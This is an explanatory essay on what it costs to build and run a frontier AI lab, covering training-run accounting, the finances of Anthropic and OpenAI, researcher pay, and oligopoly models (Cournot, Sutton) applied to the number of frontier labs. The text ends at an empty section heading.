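# The cost of founding a frontier AI lab and its effect on competition

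## What a frontier AI lab is and what it has to pay for

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best level anyone has reached. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of work, such as drafting text, writing software and operating a computer. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI were the five labs with the most computing power at the end of 2025. Computing power is only a rough guide to which lab is ahead. Anthropic almost certainly had much less of it than OpenAI that year, yet the two compete directly for the same customers.

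Frontier AI labs spend billions of dollars a year, and the amount required helps determine who can join them. Economists call firms already in a market incumbents and firms trying to enter it entrants. The cost of entry is everything an entrant must spend before it has a model at the current frontier. People who study the industry disagree about where that cost is heading. Some expect it to keep rising until only a few giant firms can pay. Others think that followers can stay close behind the leaders for much less money, or that a small team with a new research idea can avoid most of the expense. Still others argue that the cost will climb until AI systems can do most of the work of building AI, and will then collapse. They disagree partly because they use the word "cost" for several very different sums.

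### How a lab makes a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units with a number attached to each connection between them. Engineers call these numbers weights or parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the model's errors, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. "Compute" means the computing power that does this arithmetic, measured in operations, chips or money.

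Staff and contractors first gather data (text, images and recordings), remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this can take a lot of labour. Researchers also test ideas on a small scale, such as a new network design or a different mix of data, before risking a large sum on them. The computing power used for these trials is called experiment compute, and a lab uses it all year round.

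The lab then carries out the training run, the final, large computation that produces the model. Pre-training usually takes the most compute. The network works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model more useful. Trainers show it good examples of a task, or let it attempt problems and reward the attempts that succeed. Post-training has traditionally needed less compute and more human labour than pre-training, though Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of recent progress comes from it. One shortcut is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab can distil its own large model into a cheaper one, and a rival can sometimes distil a model it does not own.

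Finally, the lab adds an interface and safety filters and opens the model to users. Running a finished model to answer users or do work is called inference. Every answer uses compute, and models that write out long reasoning before they answer use more. Some developers instead publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so that other people pay for much of the inference.

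As methods and data improve, a given amount of compute yields a more capable model. This gain in algorithmic efficiency lowers the fixed-capability cost, which is the cost of building a model as good as some past model. It doesn't necessarily lower the cost of entry, because the frontier moves too. Claims that AI is getting cheaper to build and that it is getting more expensive can therefore both be correct, if the first is about matching last year's model and the second is about matching this year's.

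### One lab, three figures

People use "the cost" of a frontier AI lab to mean different sums. The smallest is the price of one final training run. The yearly cost of staying at the frontier is much larger because it also covers experiments, salaries, inference and work on the next model. The cost of reaching the frontier from nothing is spread over several years, and for much of that time the entrant has little to sell.

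Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for the models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research and producing synthetic data (training examples generated by software). Epoch AI based this split on press reports of OpenAI's total compute bill and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. The split is approximate, but it would have to be badly wrong for the final runs to be the main expense.

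We can put rough numbers on all three for Anthropic. Its final training runs in 2025 cost about $400 million in total, if its research compute was divided up as OpenAI's was in 2024. Its operating expenses that year were $12.65 billion, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which relays a Reuters account of the company's draft prospectus for a stock-market listing. By autumn 2026 it had raised $141 billion from investors, according to the reading of the public version of that filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Any of these figures could truthfully be given as the cost of having a frontier lab, though the largest is about 350 times the smallest. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at "hundreds of millions of US dollars", which is close to the smallest figure. That is reasonable for one system, but an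 entrant that budgeted on it would run out of money very early.

### Buying, amortising and renting chips

The cost of even a single training run depends on how one accounts for the chips. A lab that buys its chips pays the full price upfront, but it can amortise that price in its accounts, spreading it over the chips' useful life and charging each run only for the part it uses up. A lab can also rent chips by the hour from a cloud company.

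The standard treatment of the difference is Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. Their model assumes that chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar, at a pace that leaves a chip with about 72% of its value after a year. For a run of ordinary length the formula comes down to this:

amortised cost ≈ value of the chips at the start × years of use × 0.32

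A chip worth $10,000 at the start of a 90-day training run therefore adds about $800 to the run's cost. The cost model also adds electricity. Cottier and colleagues used it to estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million. Buying the hardware used to train it cost about $800 million.

Both figures are correct, but they apply to different firms. The $40 million applies to an incumbent that will reuse the chips for experiments or for serving customers as soon as the run ends. An entrant with no customers and no second project has to raise the $800 million or find someone who already owns the chips. (The sums are now much larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion.) Renting avoids the up-front payment but costs more per hour. Estimates based on public cloud prices were about twice as high,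 on average, as the amortised ones. Cottier and colleagues thought this overstated what leading labs pay, because those labs own their chips or negotiate private deals. A newcomer may have less room to negotiate.

### The 2024 estimates and what has changed

Cottier and colleagues applied this method to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The amortised cost of the final run grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices and on the cost of buying the hardware both grew 2.5-fold a year. Any one cost estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but the paper is useful because the three measures agree on the growth rate. If the trend continued from GPT-4's $40 million, a training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

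For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), the paper also estimated the full cost of development, including experiments and researchers' pay. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total and energy 2–6%. Staff accounted for 29–49% with equity (company shares given to employees as part of their pay) and between a fifth and a third without it.

These staff figures are rough estimates. Cottier and colleagues counted the people credited on each model's research paper, assumed for most models that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of a working week on the project, and assumed median pay of $330,000 a year. The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra, which credited 941 people and ran on Google's own chips, which are cheap for Google to use. Cottier and colleagues considered that share unusually high. Still, the estimates show that people were a major expense and electricity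 a minor one, though getting enough power is a separate difficulty.

The paper is now best read as a history of the years up to 2023. It assumed that all the compute behind a model, including experiments, came to between 1.2 and 4 times the final run. At OpenAI in 2024 the ratio was nearer ten. The two ratios are not quite comparable, because OpenAI's includes research that no released model used, but a lab has to pay for that research too. The compute used for the final run has also stopped growing so regularly. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas OpenAI had earlier used about a hundred times more with each whole-numbered generation. Epoch AI called GPT-5 an exception and expected the growth to resume, but the 2.4-fold trend is still a poor way to estimate the cost of any particular recent model. The paper also left out inference, which is one of the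 largest expenses for a lab with millions of users, along with the purchase of training data and most of the data centre around the chips.

### Anthropic's bill for 2025

Epoch AI estimated a full year's spending at one frontier lab, Anthropic, from figures that The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025. Anthropic then expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion, which implies expenses of about $9.7 billion. The Information also reported $4.1 billion for training models, and Epoch AI counted all of it as research compute. Epoch AI estimated inference less directly, from Anthropic's gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. That margin was 40%, and Epoch AI counted the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, entirely as inference.

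Subtracting both kinds of compute leaves $2.9 billion. Epoch AI lists this sum under staff, but it could not separate staff from Anthropic's other spending, so the $2.9 billion covers salaries, offices, marketing, lawyers and everything else. Epoch AI describes the estimates as "somewhat speculative". Anthropic considered the projections optimistic, and Epoch AI received them second-hand.

The draft prospectus, which Reuters described nine months later, allows a partial check.

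| 2025, in billions of dollars | Epoch AI | Draft prospectus, via Dina |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.5 | nearly 4.6 |
| All expenses | 9.7 | 12.65 |
| Compute | 6.8 (research 4.1, inference 2.7) | 7.33 (includes infrastructure) |
| Staff and everything else | 2.9 | about 5.3 |

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending was within 10% of the actual figure, but Anthropic's other spending was nearly twice what Epoch AI had estimated. Pay in shares is a likely reason, because companies often leave it out of the profit figures they show to investors. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives some support for this. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million, but a profit of $1.6 billion before pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity, which together came to about $2.3 billion. On the prospectus figures, compute was 58%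 of Anthropic's spending in 2025, compared with the 70% implied by Epoch AI's reconstruction. The split between research and inference still rests on Epoch AI's estimate alone.

The same accounts show that Anthropic had a net loss of $42 billion in 2025, most of which was not a cost of running the lab. About $34 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rise in value of financing that investors could later turn into shares. The operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $8.06 billion.

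### Starting from nothing

No set of accounts states the cost of entry directly, and Anthropic's history gives several answers. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021, and its first large funding round brought in $124 million, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a market-research profile. From the start of 2024 to September 2026 its operating expenses added up to roughly $50 billion. Yet Mowshowitz points out that of the $141 billion it raised, it still had $131 billion on hand, so on balance it had used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money. Customers had paid for most of the rest. (Sacra puts the total raised at about $125 billion, less than the company now holds, which is hard to square with its losses in earlier years.)

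None of these is the price an entrant would face today. Anthropic caught up with the frontier when it was much cheaper to reach, and the revenue that later funded it came from models it already had. An entrant has to pay for its early years without that income.

A new lab would also have to deal with suppliers who want long commitments. Anthropic rents most of its compute, but its draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of infrastructure spending over a decade, about 80% of which it could not cancel or had to pay regardless of usage. Anthropic wrote of one such contract, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." By November 2026 the total had reached $895.4 billion, according to Sacra's reading of the amended filing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. A sunk cost is spending that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Payments under a contract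 like Google's are mostly sunk, as are salaries and the compute used in failed experiments, but chips that a lab owns have some resale value.

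## How the cost of entry has risen since 2015

### OpenAI's first years

OpenAI was founded in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, with a pledge of up to $1 billion in donations. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* attributes the pledge to Elon Musk, although the launch announcement named several other donors. The founders said at the time that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

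Musk gave much less than the pledge. He testified in 2026, in a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, that he had given roughly $38 million in donations and rent payments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI has said that other donors gave more than $90 million.

In 2016, about $11 million was enough to run a new lab for a year. OpenAI spent that much and employed 52 people, The New York Times later reported, citing OpenAI's tax return. More than $7 million went to pay and benefits, which exceeded all other expenses combined.

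OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, testified at the trial that computing cost about $30 million in 2017, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had been donating $5 million a quarter and stopped during talks about the organization's future, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Even if he had continued, $20 million a year would not have covered that computing bill. The founders concluded that they would eventually need billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a charity could raise. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.

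### Anthropic's founding and the rush after ChatGPT

The seven founders of Anthropic knew in 2021 that they would need investors. Their first large round, of $124 million, was more than three times what Musk had given OpenAI, and Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022. It still had no product on sale, but it had a group of people who had already built large language models at OpenAI, and investors were evidently willing to pay for that experience.

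The sums involved rose again within months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, which the press put at $10 billion. That spring Anthropic told potential investors that it would need to spend about $1 billion over 18 months to build its next frontier model, according to documents that TechCrunch obtained. This is one of the few estimates that a lab made at the time of the cost of reaching the frontier, and it appears to have been about right. According to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and considerably more in 2024.

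Much of the new capital came from companies that sell computing power. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which takes the figure from Amazon's filings, also describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main suppliers, so some of this money returns to Amazon as payment for compute. It is still real financing, but a new lab can get financing like this only if a cloud company wants the lab as a customer.

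Labs were also hiring quickly. OpenAI had about 770 employees by November 2023, roughly fifteen times as many as in 2016.

### The sums in 2026

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic had already raised $30 billion in February, according to Sacra. Its May round was more than 500 times the size of its first, yet the May investors received only about 7% of the company. A new lab without revenue could not expect similar terms.

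Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. The company had 5,300 employees by the end of September, according to Nolan.

These amounts overstate what Anthropic had needed so far, since it still held most of what it had raised before the offering. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, less than Mowshowitz does. By that count, Anthropic would have used about $19 billion of its investors' money rather than $10 billion. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. Anthropic holds the reserve mostly to back its future computing contracts.

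Until recently Anthropic also avoided buying many chips. Tully points out that it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.945 billion over the same six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A lab could therefore reach the frontier by renting nearly everything. Anthropic is now starting to buy the chips for some data centres that other companies operate. This will require far more money upfront, because chips and related equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost.

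Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes planned projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond the labs' current profits. It nevertheless concludes, from Anthropic's case, that financing is unlikely to stop frontier compute from growing in the near future. Anthropic has billions of dollars in sales, so its case is weak evidence about whether a newcomer could raise the money.

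### How reliable the accounts are

The quality of the evidence differs between the two companies. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. It added third-quarter results in early November and filed a third amendment on 17 November. Its shares closed their first day on the Nasdaq at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, but quarterly figures can be unaudited.

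OpenAI has no public accounts of this kind. It has filed confidentially for a public offering, which investors, as of late October 2026, expected in 2027 (Parekh 2026, *AI: Anthropic's S-1*). Its spending figures come from testimony, leaks and outside estimates. Brockman's sworn testimony is more reliable than a leak, but he gave round numbers, and his 2026 figure was a forecast made in May.

### Two records of compute spending

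Brockman testified that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. That is nearly 1,700 times the figure for 2017, which means spending multiplied by an average of 2.3 each year. Epoch AI calculates that the 2026 figure is triple the one for 2025, so most of the increase in dollars falls between those two years.

The starting figure is uncertain. OpenAI's 2017 tax return lists $7.9 million for cloud computing, about a quarter of its spending that year, whereas Brockman's $30 million would be almost all of it. Hardware purchases or donated cloud time could explain some of the gap, or Brockman may have meant a broader total. Over nine years, even a fourfold error in the starting figure changes the yearly growth factor only from 2.3 to 2.6.

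Anthropic's record is shorter and better documented. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. This is fourfold growth a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI (You).

| Compute spending | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 to 2026 (Brockman) | $30 million | $50 billion, expected | 2.3-fold |
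| OpenAI, 2017 to 2026 (tax return for the start) | $7.9 million | $50 billion, expected | 2.6-fold |
| OpenAI, 2025 to 2026 | about $17 billion | $50 billion, expected | 3-fold |
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | $433 million | $7.33 billion | 4.1-fold |
| Anthropic, 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | $433 million | about $40 billion, yearly rate | 4.2-fold |

The last row depends on a quarter that may not be typical. Anthropic's compute costs rose from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.6 billion in the second, then nearly doubled in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the return to a loss to $5 billion of computing capacity that Anthropic took on short-term deals. Without that capacity, the growth factor since 2023 falls to about 3.4. That figure probably understates the growth, since Anthropic presumably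 needed the capacity, but a single quarter is a weak basis for a trend. Sales growth also slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose to $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic took in about $2.10 of revenue for each dollar of compute in the second quarter and about $1.70 in the third.

Growth this fast probably can't last long. OpenAI aims to spend roughly $600 billion in total on compute through 2030, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. If that total starts with the $50 billion for 2026, spending can grow by only about 45% a year. At the recent threefold rate, the total would pass $600 billion during 2028. OpenAI's plans for physical capacity imply faster growth, however. Epoch AI reports an internal forecast that the company's data-centre capacity will rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the "low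 double-digit" range in 2027. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, 12 gigawatts would cost about $456 billion to build, though OpenAI wouldn't necessarily be the one paying. The two plans are hard to reconcile unless growth slows sharply after 2027 or the spending target is out of date.

### Why total spending outgrew the training run

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year up to 2023. OpenAI's compute bill has grown at about the same pace over the company's history. Total spending has grown faster than that only in the last few years, but three years of fourfold growth multiplies a cost by 64, compared with 14 at 2.4-fold.

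Serving customers accounts for part of the gap. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and it needed compute for every answer it sold. This spending is not really a cost of entry, because a lab doesn't incur it until it has users, whom it can charge for it. The incumbents' compute bills have therefore grown faster than the amount an entrant must raise from investors, but nobody outside the labs can say by how much, because the split between research and inference in 2026 is not public.

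Research has also become more expensive relative to the final run. At OpenAI in 2024, as Epoch AI estimated, the final runs took only about a tenth of research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason why the rest might keep growing. Neither researchers nor experiment compute is much use without the other. Tadepalli borrows a simple formula for this from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

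software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose that AI tools double a lab's research labour, which here includes work done by AI systems. With the same compute, progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.46 (2 to the power 0.55), because the lab doesn't have enough chips to test all its good ideas. If the lab also doubles its compute, progress doubles. Each extra chip is worth more to the lab once its researchers are more productive, so it has a strong reason to buy more. The exponents are guesses, but Tadepalli argues that the conclusion doesn't depend on this equation, only on labour and compute being poor substitutes for each other.

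Cost estimates also depend on how the training run is defined. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now also spend heavily on post-training, distillation and generating synthetic data. A narrow definition of "the training run" can leave out all of this spending, even though it is part of the developer's cloud bill.

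The final training runs may also be smaller than outsiders believed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

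A training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that went on sale in 2022, at $2 per chip-hour. The H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours. Newer chips should do the work for less. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 would have paid for about 70 such runs.

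Kaplan's statement covers most of one company's models, so a few could be much larger, and a distilled model can seem to need little compute if the count omits the larger model used to train it. Other labs may also train on a different scale. The highest figure in Epoch AI's database is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 940 septillion operations, or 9.4 × 10^26, according to Our World in Data. That is an outside estimate, and Kaplan says such estimates ran too high for Claude. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure at all, including many of the newest and best. The database is good evidence that training compute grew roughly 4.3-fold a year over the long period since 2010, but weaker evidence about 2026, when labs had mostly stopped disclosing the numbers.

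Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, yet still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if labs use most of their compute on experiments to find better algorithms. The price of the final training run would then be a poor guide to what an entrant needs, unless the entrant can learn the results of such experiments from others.

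### What researchers cost

Good researchers were expensive from the start. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, its first research director, more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was purely a non-profit. Top hires cost far more in 2025, when Meta recruited staff for its new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the unit.

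Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a small number of people in senior roles could get offers of that size, and that the offers were not simply signing bonuses. Both men had reasons to slant their accounts, but reports of individual deals suggest that a few people did receive offers that large. According to The New York Times, Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. One year of that package was worth more than five times OpenAI's entire budget for 2016.

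Pay for beginners has stayed much closer to ordinary professional salaries. OpenAI's residency and Anthropic's fellowship, two programmes for people new to AI research, have advertised pay equivalent to around $200,000 a year. That is close to the top salary that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that publishes open-weight models, advertised for research jobs in early 2025, about 1.5 million yuan ($210,000). These figures exclude shares, which can be worth more than the salary at the American labs.

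Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how much more labs now pay their staff. Its pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity came to about $2.3 billion in the first half of 2026. For the third quarter, Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion, a profit of about $1.8 billion before those items. The operating loss after them was $567 million, which implies that they came to about $2.4 billion. The nine-month total is nearly $890,000 for each of the 5,300 employees. The true average is lower by whatever went to charities, and a few senior people probably hold a large part of the rest. Even so, the median of $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues assumed for 2023 looks very low for a leading lab in 2026.

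Employees have been able to sell some of these shares. In February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former staff to sell $5–6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to Sacra. Its valuation had nearly tripled by May, so anyone who kept their shares did much better. An entrant hiring these people has to compete with any equity they would give up by leaving, as well as their salaries.

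The incumbents can afford this because they earn so much per person. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that yearly revenue per employee was roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI. Headcount has also grown more slowly than compute, at about threefold a year at Anthropic and 1.7-fold at OpenAI on counts drawn from press reports. (Some market-research firms count about twice as many people at OpenAI.)

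Compute still costs more than staff even at companies with far smaller budgets. It accounts for at least 57% of total spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Awesome Capital (2026). In 2016, by contrast, OpenAI spent nearly two-thirds of its money on pay. A new lab with 52 employees paid an average of $1 million each would now spend $52 million a year on staff. That is almost five times OpenAI's whole 2016 budget, but less than half the $140 million cost of a single training run of 10^26 operations.

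## The view that only a few firms can afford to compete

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects frontier AI to settle into an industry of "three, maybe four" firms. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared the industry to cloud computing, where a few companies earn profits that are neither enormous nor zero.

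Amodei thinks cloud computing has few providers because it takes a great deal of capital to enter and a great deal of skill to run. This differs from social networks, which tend towards monopoly because each new user makes the network more useful to everyone else. He imagines someone asking for $100 billion to break into an industry like cloud computing. The investor has to risk the money and also bet that the newcomer can do everything the incumbents have spent years learning to do. Patel added that the newcomer's arrival would reduce the profits that had attracted it, and Amodei agreed. Incumbents can therefore earn decent margins for a long time without attracting a challenger.

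Amodei expects AI labs to be better protected from competition than cloud companies, because models differ more than rented computers do. Claude, GPT and Gemini are each good at different things, even within programming, so a customer who prefers one has some reason to pay more for it.

Amodei also described a risk that is probably greater for entrants than for Anthropic. A lab has to order computing power a year or two before using it. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of compute and its revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He was explaining why Anthropic doesn't buy more, but Anthropic can forecast demand from several years of sales, while an entrant has to order before it has any.

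Amodei had an interest in this view being accepted, since Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus less than four months later and investors like to hear that competition will be limited. But whether his argument is right doesn't depend on his motives, and most of it can be checked.

### How a model can make money while its lab loses it

A group of leading labs can last only if its members can make a profit, and in early 2026 they were losing money. Amodei explains why with a hypothetical example. A model cost $1 billion to train last year. This year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. But the lab is also spending $10 billion this year to train the next model, so it reports a loss of $7 billion for the year (4 − 1 − 10). If training costs stopped growing, the same lab would make a profit every year.

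Amodei thinks the growth has to stop eventually, because the industry's compute is growing about threefold a year, while he guesses that even an economy transformed by AI might grow 10–20% a year. He also thinks labs will choose to limit their research, because its returns diminish. A lab that raises the research share of its compute from 50% to 70% has only 1.4 times as much research compute, which improves its models slightly. It may earn more by using that extra compute to serve customers.

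Patel objected that a frontier lab can't treat training its next model as optional. A lab that stopped training would keep its profits for perhaps two months, until its rivals had something better, because its margin depends on how good the alternatives are. If Patel is right, the labs' profits last only as long as AI keeps improving and they keep up. Amodei disagreed, and answered with the comparison to cloud computing. That comparison gives a reason to expect few rivals, but it doesn't explain why customers would keep paying a premium for a model that one of those rivals had matched.

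Whether each model makes money depends on which costs are counted. Anthropic's gross margin of about 40% on 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion left it with roughly $1.8 billion after the cost of serving customers. That is several times the estimate given earlier of about $400 million for its final training runs in 2025, but less than half of its estimated $4.1 billion of research compute. The full cost of the models on sale lies between these two figures, because final runs depend on earlier experiments, but some of the research was for models that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

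### How many firms the market can hold

Amodei mentioned in passing that the industry should reach a Cournot equilibrium. The term comes from a model of a market with a few sellers, which the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described in 1838. Each seller chooses how much to sell, knowing that selling more will lower the price for everyone. If firms can enter freely but each must pay a fixed cost, the model gives a formula for the number of firms.

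Let the price be P = a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity sold, a is the price at which nobody buys and b is how fast the price falls as sales grow. Each extra unit costs c to supply. Each firm also pays a fixed cost F every year to be in the market at all, which for an AI lab would be mostly research and training. If n identical firms compete, each one sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)), and the price ends up above c by (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before its fixed cost:

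profit before fixed cost = (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

New firms enter as long as this profit is larger than F. Setting the two equal gives the number of firms at which entry stops, which has to be rounded down to a whole number:

n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

The quantity (a − c)²/b measures the size of the market. Suppose it is $400 billion a year. A monopolist would then make a quarter of that, $100 billion, before paying its fixed cost, F. If F is $16 billion, the formula gives √(400/16) − 1, or four firms. Each makes exactly $16 billion before paying F, and a fifth firm would cut that to about $11 billion, so no other firm enters. If F is $4 billion, the number of firms rises to nine.

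F is a yearly sum, but a one-off cost of entry can be converted into one. An investor who wants a 16% annual return on Amodei's $100 billion needs $16 billion a year, which is the value of F in the four-firm case.

| Size of market, (a − c)²/b | Fixed cost per firm, F | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $16 billion | 4 |
| $400 billion | $4 billion | 9 |
| $1,600 billion | $16 billion | 9 |
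| $1,600 billion | $64 billion | 4 |

The number of firms depends only on the ratio of F to the size of the market, so the rise in labs' spending since 2015 doesn't by itself show that the industry has room for fewer labs. The relevant ratio may even have fallen at Anthropic, whose compute bill was about 1.6 times its revenue in 2025 and about 0.6 times in the third quarter of 2026. This is only weak evidence about the industry, because the bill includes inference and Anthropic may have taken some of its new sales from other labs.

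The model is also weaker evidence than it first seems that a few leaders will make lasting profits. In the four-firm example, every firm charges well above its running costs, as Amodei expects, but has nothing left after paying F. Some profit can survive because the number of firms has to be a whole number. If F were $12 billion, four firms would each keep $4 billion a year, and a fifth would still stay out because its entry would push each firm's profit before F below $12 billion. Much larger profits should attract entrants unless something besides money keeps them out. Amodei's argument therefore depends on his point about expertise.

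In Cournot's model, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. This suits industries in which firms commit to capacity long in advance, as AI labs do. In Bertrand competition, sellers of near-identical products have spare capacity and can undercut each other. Two firms are then enough to push the price down to marginal cost, and neither recovers its fixed cost.

### Why a bigger market may not bring more firms

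In the third row of the table, the number of labs rises from four to nine if the market for AI quadruples and the fixed cost stays the same. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why the number of firms often doesn't rise this way when a market grows.

Sutton distinguished two kinds of sunk cost. Exogenous sunk costs are set by technology, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. As the market grows, more firms can cover them. Endogenous sunk costs are chosen by firms, such as spending on advertising or research that makes customers prefer their product. A better product earns more in a bigger market, so every firm has reason to spend more on improving its own. The fixed cost then grows with the market, as in the last row of the table, where the number of firms stays at four.

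Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries across six countries. Where the market was large, many firms could make near-identical goods such as salt and sugar, but a few firms dominated heavily advertised goods such as breakfast cereals even in the largest countries. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), he extended the theory to research.

Let G be the industry's total yearly profit before research costs. Suppose that any firm that spends K times as much on research as the current top spender could win at least a share α of G. If the top spender's budget is R, outspending it costs KR and brings in at least αG. Some firm will do this unless KR is at least αG, so R must be at least αG/K. The top spender must also be able to pay for R out of its own share of G, so that share must be at least α/K, regardless of the industry's size. For example, if doubling the leader's research budget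 would win half the market, then α/K is a quarter, and at least one firm must hold at least a quarter of the market.

This seems to describe frontier AI better than a fixed cost F does. The labs have raised their research budgets as their sales have grown, and a general-purpose model is close to the extreme case, since one research programme improves the product for programmers, lawyers and doctors. Sutton found that an industry can spend heavily on research and still have many firms if different customers need separate lines of research. The few-firms view would therefore be weaker if customers moved to specialised models developed largely independently of the general ones.

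This view would also be weaker if α were small because outspending a rival didn't produce a lasting lead. Patel made a similar point to Amodei, saying that few technologies spread as fast as improvements in AI algorithms, so a firm's advantages may naturally pass to its rivals. He added that AI research depends unusually heavily on raw intellectual power, which advanced AI would make abundant. Amodei accepted that AI able to build AI might remove the barriers around every industry, but he placed that well beyond the powerful systems he expects in the next few years. Research already spreads between firms, though, through published methods, departing staff and distillation. If a follower can get most of the benefit of a leader's research without paying for it, the leader's budget does little to keep competitors out.

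### A forecast of monopoly and the price war that followed

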